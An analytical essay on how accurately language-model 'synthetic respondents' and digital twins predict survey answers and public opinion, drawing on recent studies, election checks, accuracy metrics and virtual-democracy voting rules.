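Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, measuring 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Twins were scored on how close their answers came to the person's, so answering 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for profiles with only 14 demographic traits,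 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. Using nearly 500 more answers than the demographic profiles did raised the average score by only 0.002.

The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated people's answers with their twins' answers across people. The correlation averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic profiles and 0.08 with no information. The twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations, so it was about as accurate as the average of 10 randomly chosen people.

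Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) got much better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views, and the participants also filled in surveys. The updated version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions, after removing questions that overlapped with the interview.

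| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't give all the same answers when asked again, so 79.5 percent is a more sensible target than 100. Using interviews and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic profile's accuracy and that target. Predicting from the demographic profile alone was barely more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone, even with a recent and capable model. A conventional machine-learning method got 72.6 percent right using other participants' answers to each question. Claude matched that accuracy without seeing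 anyone's answer to the question it was predicting.

Some of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they measure accuracy. According to Peng and colleagues, the earlier version of Park's study calculated correlations across questions for each person, which can be high even if every twin is identical. If nearly everyone agrees with one statement and disagrees with another, a model that gives everybody those two answers will look accurate. But the twins still do well on the revised study's stricter measures, so the choice of questions probably matters more. Park's twins predicted answers about politics, religion and family from an interview about the person's life and views. When they predicted choices in economic games for real money, using interviews and surveys was no more accurate than using demographic traits. Peng's outcomes were also very different from the 500 questions.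 For a consultation on chatbot behavior, a person's votes on thirty statements about chatbots may be more useful than an interview about their life.

There is money on this side too. Peng and colleagues note that Simile, a startup based on Park's work, recently raised $100 million.

### What replaces the pooled answers

The language-model methods differ from MRP in where they get their information.

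| Method | Information about the question | Information about the person |
|---|---|---|
| MRP | Other people's answers to it | Recorded traits |
| Description in a prompt | The model's training text | Recorded traits |
| Training on past surveys | Its wording, and any answers from other people or years | The person's other answers |
| Digital twin | The model's training text | The person's other answers or interview |

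In MRP, a group's own answers have a known weight that grows with the number of answers. A language model prompted with a description of the group has no such mechanism. When it estimates the opinions of older women in Wyoming, nobody can say how much of the estimate comes from text about them and how much from a general idea of rural Americans, and the estimate includes no interviews that could correct it.

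MRP also gives a range for each estimate. These ranges were often too narrow in the tests on US states, but they do reflect how many people answered and how much groups differ. Synthetic answers have no comparable range. A researcher can calculate a margin of error from the number of synthetic respondents, but it measures only how much the result would change if the same model answered again. Adding synthetic respondents shrinks that margin but leaves the model's bias unchanged.

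If the bias is 6.5 points and answers vary as much as coin tosses, the typical error is 6.9 points with 500 synthetic respondents and 6.5 points with 5,000. Morris and colleagues at Verasight found almost the same pattern when they increased their sample from 500 to 5,000, and the average error went from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The usual formula would give the larger sample a margin of error of 1.4 points.

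Looking at the spread of results across several models and prompts is more informative, but it misses any error they share. When Verasight combined a GPT model with a Claude model, the overall error stayed the same. Detecting a shared bias requires people's real answers to the question, and even a small number can help correct it.

### Exaggerated and compressed differences

The Pew Research Center published its own test of digital twins in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) concludes that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

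Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, found the same for political parties. They gave about 30 language models descriptions of participants in a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans and asked for each person's position on 30 policy issues. They then used all 30 answers to place each real and synthetic respondent on a single political scale. In 26 of the 27 models they analyzed this way, the synthetic Democrats and Republicans were further apart than the real ones. In the median model, the distance was about three times the real one. The models relied heavily on party and much less on other traits.

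Verasight's most elaborate test had the opposite result. Its synthetic Democrats leaned left too little and its synthetic Republicans leaned right too little, so both groups were too close to an even split. The average errors were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for Independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole population.

Two differences in method can explain most of this conflict. One is how the researchers extracted the answers. Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans support a policy, and the model's estimates match these figures exactly. If the researchers take the most likely answer for each person, the results will show every Democrat supporting the policy and every Republican opposing it. If the model gives probabilities and the researchers average them, the party figures will be correct. Shor and colleagues collected one position per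 person, whereas Verasight's model gave probabilities.

The other difference is the source of the party labels. Shor's profiles contained the party each respondent had reported. Verasight's census records do not include party, so the company predicted it from demographic and geographic traits, and used separate models to predict ideology and past vote. A synthetic Democrat could therefore easily have conservative views and a past vote for Trump, which is rare among real Democrats. The last row of the table assumes that a quarter of each party's synthetic members have a profile that otherwise fits the other party, and that the model answers accordingly.

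| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 55% |
| Likeliest answer for each person | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
| Averaged probabilities | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 55% |
| Averaged probabilities, mixed-up profiles | 67.5% | 42.5% | 25 points | 55% |

Verasight's other results support this explanation. The flattening did not affect Black people, young people or graduates, whose traits came directly from the census records. The company's first test used the party that real respondents had given and asked for answers instead of probabilities. In that test, GPT-4o-mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points, Futurism reported. But the model and the prompt also changed between the tests. Verasight could settle the question by giving GPT-5.4 the same prompt with real party labels, but it has not reported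 doing so.

The findings thus conflict mostly because the procedures differ, and neither holds for language models in general. Models usually exaggerate when they are given someone's party and have to choose one answer. More information about the person reduces the exaggeration. Park and colleagues found that models given demographic profiles overstated how strongly attitudes line up with ideology. Adding interviews and surveys removed 60 percent of that excess and about half of the error in average answers.

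The whole-population averages in the table hardly move, and the same happens with real models. Gemini 3 Flash had one of the lowest overall errors in Shor's comparison, with a median of 6.7 points across the 30 issues. Its median error was 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. These errors were largely in opposite directions, so they canceled out in the total, and a check against national figures alone would have missed them.

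### Rare groups, prompts and models

Companies often promote synthetic respondents as a way to reach people whom surveys struggle to recruit. Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls substantially for such groups, giving Black Republicans as an example. Their detailed results, for GPT-3.5, are more mixed. The average error for the 121 Black Republicans in the survey was 27 points, slightly less than the 30 points for all Republicans. However, the model correctly predicted which side the majority of Black Republicans took on only half of the 30 issues, compared with 80 percent for all Republicans. An error of 27 points is more likely to put the majority on the wrong side when a group is closely divided. Errors were larger for Republicans than for Democrats in nearly all the models and at every model size, which agrees with Pew's finding.

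Changing a prompt can change the results even when the information in it stays the same. Shor and colleagues described 200 people to GPT-3.5, listing details such as age and ideology in 100 different random orders. The highest and lowest estimates of support differed by 6 points for increasing border patrols and by 20 for allowing abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. The standard deviation across the 100 runs was only about 2 points on most issues. Some of that may be ordinary randomness in the model's output, since the share of heads in 200 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Repeating a single order 100 times would show how much. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model, so the effect may differ in size in current models.

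Adding information to a prompt has unpredictable effects. At Verasight, making the model reason through each profile step by step cut the average error from 8.0 to 6.7 points. Supplying current news made most estimates worse, because the model treated national figures in the news as instructions for how each person should answer, and the synthetic respondents became more alike. In an earlier test, adding people's voting history and their view of tariffs, and switching to a newer model, improved the estimates of voting for Congress but worsened those of Trump's approval. How much weight added information gets in a prompt depends on the model's training on text, whereas a regression estimates that weight from the data, and the researcher finds out the effect of a prompt only by comparing the results with real answers.

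Prompts can also contain part of the answer. Verasight's early synthetic respondents almost never answered "don't know". For the fourth test, the company told the model to give that answer a probability of 2 to 5 percent on familiar questions and 18 to 35 percent on obscure ones. The "don't know" rates in the model's output therefore reflect the researchers' assumptions.

Better models have improved predictions less than one might expect. In Shor's comparison, GPT-5 mini predicted 70.5 percent of individual positions correctly and GPT-3.5 predicted 69.9 percent. Claude 3 Haiku did best at 72.1 percent, and always choosing the majority position would have scored about 57 percent. Many of the models Shor compared were small and all are now dated, but Verasight also found that GPT-5.4 did no better than its smaller version. In Park's study, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 12 points when it received interviews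 and survey answers. At present, information about the person seems to matter more than the choice of model.

### Realistic answers from unrealistic people

Synthetic respondents can match the public's overall answers to every question and still combine those answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half of a population agrees with both of two statements and the other half disagrees with both. A program that tosses a coin for each answer will correctly get 50 percent agreement with each statement. But half of its synthetic people will agree with one statement and disagree with the other, which nobody in the real population does.

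Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure how closely synthetic respondents match individual real people. They treat each person's answers to 100 survey questions as a point and find the distance from each real person to the nearest synthetic one. They then take the distance that 95 percent of real people fall within and divide it by the corresponding distance between real people. A second sample of real people scores 1, and a higher score means the synthetic sample leaves some people without a close counterpart.

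They tested six models on two US surveys, within groups such as women in their thirties.

| Source of the synthetic people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

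All six models did worse than the equivalent of the coin-tossing program. They were at a disadvantage, because both statistical methods used real answers from the group in question and the language models did not. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore adjusted the models' answers so that the percentages for each question were right. The scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the first survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the second. These scores are better than those for independent answers but worse than those for the statistical model of pairs.

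The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3, Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 produced synthetic people who clustered around typical profiles, so anyone with an unusual mix of views had no counterpart. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano and two other models produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly better than independent answers on that survey, but they also shifted toward typical profiles. Showing a model all of a synthetic person's earlier answers, instead of up to three, improved the score in every case.

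Kim and Lee found a milder form of this loss of variety. Their model reproduced the differences between demographic groups well, especially between groups defined by education or politics, but underestimated how much people disagreed within most groups.

Generating more synthetic people fixes the problem very slowly. With 10,000 synthetic people for every 100 real ones, three of the language models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13, while independent answers reached 1.00. By extrapolation, the models would need 500,000 to 700,000 synthetic people. A consultation that sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes, as Anthropic's did, depends on how each person's answers combine. Synthetic votes could match the public on each of the 275 statements and still produce opinion groups that do not exist.

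## What a prediction can be checked against

Kumagae and Kaneko could show that synthetic people were unrealistic because they had real people's answers for comparison. Any figure for a model's accuracy depends on such a comparison, and some comparisons prove much more than others. The table starts with the comparisons that establish the most about a whole population's opinion. Held-out answers are real answers that researchers hide from a model and then have it predict.

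| Check | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Election or referendum result | Errors in the level of support, including those due to people who avoid surveys | Nonvoters' views, and every issue not on the ballot |
| Administrative record | The same errors, with no turnout to guess | Anything other than recorded facts and behavior |
| Larger or better survey | Errors on the question itself, for the population and for groups | Errors that both sources share |
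| Held-out answers | Failure to predict people who took the same survey | Whether those people resemble everyone else |
| The same person asked again | How stable people's answers are | Whether the stable answers are sincere |

An election result is still an imperfect measure of opinion, because it depends on who votes. In the last three weeks before the 2026 US midterms, polls put Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, and they won it by about 14. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, blames most of the miss on pollsters' models of who would turn out. In surveys he ran with Verasight that September and October, people who said they would definitely vote favored Democrats by 15.2 points, yet his final published poll had them only 12 ahead. If he is right, the pollsters' interviews measured opinion quite well, and checking them against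 the election result understates their accuracy. He acknowledges that his data can't rule out every kind of nonresponse, such as former Trump voters switching parties and avoiding surveys.

Ballots are also secret, so an election gives no true figure for young people or graduates. Those figures come from surveys of voters.

### Opinions about AI have no election

There is no vote or official record of how bluntly people think a chatbot should correct its users. Developers record which of two responses a user preferred, but these choices are about single conversations and don't measure the public's opinion of a rule. The best available check is a survey that asks the same question of people recruited in a more reliable way. A large sample alone does not make a survey reliable, as the Facebook vaccination survey showed.

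Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is a good example of such a survey. Pew recruits its panel by random selection, and 5,119 members answered, with a margin of sampling error of 1.6 points. Of the panelists invited, 87 percent took part, but the response rate falls to 3 percent when it also counts people who had declined to join the panel or had left it. If 3.3 percent of a rule's supporters responded but only 2.7 percent of its opponents did, an even split would appear as 55 percent support, an error about three times the stated margin.

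A better survey can therefore reveal large errors in a model but not small ones. If a model's estimates typically differ from the survey by 5 points, and the survey's own typical error is 3 points, the model's typical error is √(25 − 9) = 4 points, provided the two sets of errors are unrelated. If they tend to be in the same direction, the model's error is larger than this calculation suggests. Estimates for groups are even harder to check because fewer people are surveyed in each group. For a group that makes up a tenth of Pew's sample, the margin of error would be about 5 points.

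### Leakage

The result a language model is supposed to predict may already be in its training data. Researchers call this leakage, and it can let a model reproduce a result without predicting it. Most tests of synthetic respondents have used past elections and published surveys, and Verasight points out that such tests cannot distinguish prediction from recall. In the company's earlier work, Morris and colleagues got far better estimates on voting and presidential approval than on an event that happened after the model was trained. Leakage would produce that pattern, but the questions also differ in how closely answers follow party, which could explain it too.

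MRP doesn't have this problem in the same form, because the researcher knows every number that went into the model. With a language model, nobody outside the developer can easily list what data it was trained on. Choosing a recent survey helps only until the next model is trained, because that model's training data may include the survey.

A model can legitimately use old polls if the goal is simply a good forecast. But a model that repeats last month's polls will be accurate as long as pollsters keep asking people, so its accuracy on those questions is poor evidence of how well it would predict answers to a question nobody has polled.

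The information a model is given about a person can also contain the answer it is meant to predict. After comparing 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions, Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated questions in their two-hour interview. Participants still directly stated their answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions during the interviews, and answers to about four in ten more could be inferred from what they said. Using such information is legitimate if a consultation plans to interview people at the same length, but it would be misleading to expect the same accuracy on a subject the interview did not cover.

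The surest protection is to record the prediction before the true answer exists.

### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight forecast the 2026 Senate elections by extending its synthetic polling method from the country to individual states, using a population table with 21 million cells. It adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. For each of 14 competitive states, it drew 1,000 profiles, and GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, estimated how likely each synthetic person was to vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

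| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Typical error without that average lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |

The last row removes the average lean from the error, as in √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0. The synthetic forecasts' stronger Republican lean accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in squared error between the two methods. The synthetic respondents were only somewhat worse than the polls at predicting differences between states.

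They were compared with polls in a year when the polls were unusually inaccurate. By Morris's count, Democrats beat their final polling averages in 18 of 22 Senate races, by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. The polling miss across all the contests he examined was the fourth largest since 1998, so a method that avoided pollsters' mistakes had a good chance to outperform the polls.

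The test covered only fourteen races. Even if the errors in different states were independent, chance alone would make a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points uncertain by about 1.6 points, and the synthetic and real polls differed by only one race in the number of winners called. The test is good evidence that this synthetic poll did not beat real ones, but weaker evidence of how far behind it was.

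Verasight sells surveys of real people, so the result favors its business. Freezing the forecasts limited its ability to influence the result afterward, but a company that sold synthetic respondents might have built a better system. The returns were also preliminary, from November 5, two days after the election, and the Democrats' lead in the House vote kept growing as counting continued. If every Senate margin moved another point toward the Democrats, the errors would be about 9.0 points for the synthetic respondents and 7.0 for the polls, so the polls would still be more accurate.

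Verasight compared its synthetic voters with the CNN Voter Poll by demographic group. The differences between synthetic groups were usually in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but they were too small, the same flattening Verasight found in its earlier test with averaged probabilities. The worst errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. The ground truth here is another survey, and Verasight was a primary data contributor to it, so it may include some of the company's own respondents.

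*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) predicted the national House vote using synthetic voters. Each had a biography and memories of important events, and some were also given current news. The model answered questions about turnout and candidates in stages meant to resemble how people answer a survey, and MRP turned the answers into national and district estimates. The predicted Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The researchers, who include Cerina and Duch, treated the 10-point difference as a sign of persistent leftward bias.

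The vote count changes that assessment. *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (Montanaro and Conley, 2026) reported 56 percent for Democrats and 42 percent for Republicans, and Political Wire's *Democrats' National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026) put the lead at 14.2 points by December 2. Compared with that lead, the synthetic estimate was 4.5 points too high and the polling average was 5.5 points too low. If the synthetic estimate had been checked only against polls, it would have appeared to be off by 10 points, more than twice its actual error.

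This estimate comes from a single weekly wave, and the researchers call its uncertainty substantial. A method that runs 10 points to the left of the polls will look accurate in the rare year when the polls greatly underestimate Democrats. In the same election, though in different contests, Verasight's method leaned toward Republicans and this one toward Democrats. There is no sign of a standard correction that would fix synthetic polls in general.

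### Accuracy compared with people's own consistency

People change some of their answers when asked again, so researchers often report normalized accuracy, which is a model's accuracy divided by the participants' agreement with themselves. In the first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues used interviews with participants to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, and 68.85 percent of the predictions were correct. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81.25 percent of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, hence the widely quoted result that the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as people replicating their own answers.

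It is easy to read this as 85 percent of the way to a perfect copy. But a program that knows nothing about anyone doesn't score zero. The figures from the revised study give these ratios:

| Basis of the prediction | Normalized accuracy | Progress from the most common answer to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic traits | 76% | 5% |
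| Interview | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 92% | 67% |

A normalized accuracy of 87 percent from an interview is therefore only halfway between the accuracy possible with no knowledge of the individual and the accuracy possible with their earlier answers.

Normalized accuracy also doesn't show how many answers a model gets wrong. Suppose people repeat their answer to one question 80 percent of the time and to another 60 percent of the time. A model with a normalized accuracy of 85 percent on both gets 68 percent of answers right on the first question and 51 percent on the second. If the second question has two options, random guessing would do about as well.

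Normalized accuracy can also exceed 100 percent. Suppose nobody has a firm view on a question, and everyone independently answers "agree" with a probability of 70 percent each time. People will match their own earlier answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. Predicting "agree" for everyone uses no information about individuals, since they don't differ in this example, but it will be right 70 percent of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 70/58 = 121 percent.

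The interval between interviews also matters, because some people may remember their answers after two weeks. On 108 of 131 questions, Park's participants were more consistent than people the General Social Survey interviewed again after two years. A model with the same raw accuracy would get a higher ratio against the two-year consistency figure.

Simulations that predict individuals accurately can also still get the total wrong. In the revised study, simulations based on interviews and surveys still varied less than real people, with 87 percent of the real standard deviation. In five experiments run with both the participants and their simulations, the simulated effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with the real ones but were typically about five times too large.

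Three of the researchers founded Simile, the startup based on this work, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the study afterward.

### Simple baselines

If 85 percent of people agree with a statement, predicting agreement for everyone gives 85 percent accuracy. A language model that also gets 85 percent may have learned nothing about who disagrees. Researchers therefore need to report the accuracy of a very simple method on the same people and questions, but many early studies did not.

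*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses as its main baseline a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with each combination of demographic traits. On ten General Social Survey questions, the table was right 58.9 percent of the time. None of four language models did better, and one did 9 points worse. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8 percent of the time and the best language model 27.7 percent. Giving partial credit for near misses did not reverse either result.

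The same models were much better at predicting populations. When they gave a probability for each option, their overall distributions of US answers were very close to the real ones. But they exaggerated the differences between groups so much that a team using them to find the group most in favor of something would have picked the wrong group at least half the time.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave language models more information, drawn from a survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the 2024 election. The models received each person's demographic traits and answers to 28 questions, and predicted their answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the percentage of the population that gave each answer to those 14 questions, which showed the models the most common answer.

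| Test | Information about each person | Simple baseline | Best language model | Statistical model trained on others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, US | Demographic traits | 58.9% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| Ku and colleagues, Taiwan | Traits and 28 answers | 46.6% | 52.1% | 58.3% |
| Park and colleagues, US | Interview and survey answers | 59.3% | 72.8% | 72.6% |

The simple baseline is the lookup table in the first row and the most common answer in the others. The questions differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row. The language models improved on the baseline when given a person's own answers, but not when given only demographic traits. In Taiwan, a statistical model given only those traits reached 47.0 percent, so it also gained almost nothing from them.

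Defenders of synthetic respondents can fairly object that the statistical models in these comparisons learned from hundreds or thousands of people who had answered the very question being predicted, while the language models did not. A lookup table can't be built for a question nobody has asked. The tests show that language models are a poor replacement for simple statistics when real answers are available, but they don't settle how useful language models are for new questions. For a new question about chatbots, more suitable baselines would be the result for the most similar question already asked or an experienced pollster's guess, and there is little reason to use a language model that can't beat them.

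The models that Chen and Ku tested were also small or somewhat dated. But larger models were not consistently better in either study, and Park, using Claude Opus 5.5, likewise found that demographic traits alone barely helped.

### When the asked answers are wrong

Surveys have their own flaws, so it is arguably unfair to mark a model down for failing to reproduce survey answers. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real opinion on the issues they are asked about in surveys and make up an answer on the spot. When interviewers returned, these people often gave a different answer, seemingly at random. If an asked opinion is made up in this way, a careful estimate based on everything else the person has said might be a better guide.

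This argument is partly right for random slips. Suppose everyone has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer 11 percent of the time. People would then repeat their own answers about 80 percent of the time. A model that matches 73 percent of the recorded answers would match about 79 percent of the settled views, because some of its apparent mistakes are people's slips. But a single answer from each person would match 89 percent. In this simple case, a prediction is better than one answer only if it matches people's answers more often than people repeat them, which means a normalized accuracy above 100 percent. None of Park's simulations reached that on the General Social Survey. Asking the person a second, related question is another way to reduce the noise.

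The slips also distort the totals. If 85 percent of people truly support a rule, an 11 percent slip rate reduces measured support to 77 percent, because more supporters than opponents slip. A model trained on those answers will also estimate 77 percent. If the developer requires 85 percent support, it would wrongly reject the rule whether it used the survey or the model.

Neither method can measure a view that someone hasn't formed, but a survey can at least offer a "no opinion" option or ask how strongly people feel. Ku and colleagues draw on another of Converse's ideas, that political opinions are easier to predict when party ties them together. Their language models averaged 67 percent accuracy on which party would best improve welfare and 44 percent on the economic outlook, where personal judgment matters more. Modeling is therefore least accurate on loosely connected opinions, where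 surveys most need supplementing.

Question wording also affects both methods. People may agree both that a chatbot "should refuse" to discuss a subject and that users "should be free" to raise it. A model trained on answers to the first wording learns to predict answers to that wording. To measure how much wording affects people's answers, a researcher has to give different versions to different people, which is easy in a survey. Running the same experiment on a language model would only show how wording affects the model.

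Some respondents don't try to answer truthfully. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, studied a survey of 11,114 people who had signed themselves up, as respondents to many cheap online polls do. He included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18 percent failed at least one question. Bogus respondents were especially likely to claim to be young or Hispanic, so they distort estimates for those groups the most.

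Bogus respondents also make rare opinions look more common. Suppose 5 percent of sincere respondents want chatbots to have no restrictions, and half of the bogus ones say they do. With 18 percent bogus respondents, the survey result would be 0.82 × 5 + 0.18 × 50, or about 13 percent. When tested against held-out answers from the same survey, a model that correctly predicted 5 percent would appear to be off by 8 points, while a worse model that had learned to imitate the bogus answers would appear perfect.

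Screening helped only somewhat. The trap questions sharply reduced the share of people who said yes to nearly everything, but matching respondents to voter records raised that share from 7 to 12 percent, mostly by removing honest people who had declined to give their names. All three screening methods that Mercer tested also made the survey's estimate of the 2024 presidential vote slightly worse. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, which had partly offset the survey's overstatement of Democratic support. A researcher who judged the screening by the election result, the strongest check available, would therefore have kept the fake answers.

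Random recruitment deals with this problem better than modeling does. Mercer considers panels recruited offline by random sampling generally immune to bogus respondents. In a May 2026 article, Pew Research Center calculated that someone could in theory earn $30,000 a month by using AI to fill in opt-in surveys, but about $22 by cheating on Pew's own panel.

A model built on a good random sample could well be more accurate than a poor opt-in poll. The model gets its accuracy from the sample, so this would be an advantage of good asked opinions over bad ones. *AI polls are fake polls* makes the related point that synthetic samples, unlike polls, gather no new information about what people think. Apart from random noise, which pooling many answers can reduce, the flaws of surveys limit how accurate either method can be. Survey flaws also make it harder to tell how accurate a model is.

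## When wrong predictions change a collective choice

Suppose 52 percent of a population supports a proposal, 48 percent opposes it, and a model predicts how each person would vote. If the model gets a random 20 percent of people wrong, it counts 80 percent of supporters and 20 percent of opponents as in favor. Predicted support is 0.52 × 80 + 0.48 × 20 = 51.2 percent, so the proposal still passes. A more accurate model might get 10 percent of supporters and only 2 percent of opponents wrong. Predicted support is then 0.52 × 90 + 0.48 × 2 ≈ 47.8 percent, and the proposal fails.

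| | Supporters predicted wrongly | Opponents predicted wrongly | People predicted correctly | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20% | 20% | 80% | 51.2% |
| Lopsided errors | 10% | 2% | 94% | 47.8% |

If s is the true share of supporters, and a model gets a share a of supporters and a share b of opponents wrong, then:

predicted support = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

The errors cancel out completely when sa equals (1 − s)b, meaning the model misclassifies as many supporters as opponents. When a and b are equal, the lead shrinks, here from 4 points to 2.4, but the same side stays ahead as long as the model is right more than half the time. The model with lopsided errors reverses any majority in favor smaller than about 54.5 percent. It preserves larger majorities, so the accuracy required depends on how close the decision is.

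Random errors cancel out reliably only in a large population. If each prediction had a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the errors would reverse the 52–48 result about once in 700 tries with 10,000 people, 17 percent of the time with 1,000 people, and nearly 40 percent of the time with 100.

### Virtual democracy

Virtual democracy makes decisions from predicted votes alone. A system learns each voter's preferences from example choices, predicts how each voter would vote on a new decision, and applies a voting rule to the predictions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a system with data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which people or animals a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The data contained 18.3 million choices between two outcomes, made by 1.3 million people, or about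 14 per person.

Their system describes each outcome by a list of numbers, such as how many victims there are and how old they are. For each voter, it estimates a list of weights, β, that makes the voter's choices as likely as possible under this model:

Pr(voter prefers outcome x to outcome z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here β · (x − z) is the weighted sum of the differences between the outcomes, and Φ converts it to a probability using the normal distribution. Consulting 1.3 million models would take too long when a car is about to crash, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights into a single model. They proved that, under this model, a wide range of voting rules all accept the outcome with the highest score, so the averaged weights determine the choice whichever of these rules is used.

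Averaging the weights in voters' models can give a different result from a vote. Suppose two voters have a weight of 0.5 on some feature and one has a weight of −2. The average is −0.33, so the combined model counts the feature against an option even though two of the three voters favor it. With only 14 comparisons per person, the extreme weight could easily be an estimation error. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) consider models of individual Moral Machine users too inaccurate because there are so few comparisons per user. They trained one model for each of 197 countries and let the countries vote, using rules under which a group with 20 percent of the votes should get its way on about 20 percent of decisions. When the countries disagreed enough for the method to matter, voting satisfied them more equally than a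 single global model did. Voting does not correct errors in the country models, and using one model per country hides disagreement within each country.

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) kept a separate model for each voter. They worked with a nonprofit that decides which organization, such as a food pantry, should receive each incoming food donation. The voters are donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Each compared about 100 pairs of organizations described by seven features, including distance and the date of the last donation. The models predict each voter's ranking of hundreds of organizations. They get about 90 percent of pairwise comparisons right, which leaves the question of which voting rule is most robust to errors in the other 10 percent.

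### Voting rules and random errors

Kahng and colleagues assumed that each voter has a true ranking and that the predicted ranking scatters around it according to the Mallows model:

Pr(predicted ranking) ∝ φᵈ

The exponent d is the number of pairs of options that the predicted ranking puts in the wrong order, and φ is between 0 and 1. When φ is close to 0, nearly every prediction is perfect, and when φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely. Mistakes are most common between options that the voter ranks close together. If φ is 0.2, the prediction orders neighboring options correctly 83 percent of the time, options two places apart 94 percent, and options four places apart 99.5 percent.

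They proved that the Borda count withstands this kind of error when the options' true scores are far enough apart, though the proof does not cover close scores. With m options, the Borda count gives an option m − 1 points for each voter who ranks it first, m − 2 for each who ranks it second, and so on down to 0. For any positive ε, if two options' average scores on the true rankings differ by enough, the chance that the predicted rankings put them in the wrong order is at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. A smaller ε requires a larger gap, but the required gap does not grow with the number of voters. With ε at 0.9, the chance is at most 35 percent for 10 voters and 0.003 percent for 100.

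Many other rules depend on pairwise majorities. If the majority preferences over all pairs of options form a consistent order, these rules must return that order. Kahng and colleagues proved that every rule of this type can fail even when all the majorities are large. The following example uses voters like those in their proof, but with new numbers. Suppose 55 percent of a large electorate ranks five options A, B, C, D, E, and the other 45 percent ranks them B, C, D, E, A. With φ at 0.2, the predictions get 91 percent of all pairs right, about the same as in the food system.

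| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer A to B | 55% | 46% |
| Average Borda score of A | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| Average Borda score of B | 3.45 | 3.30 |

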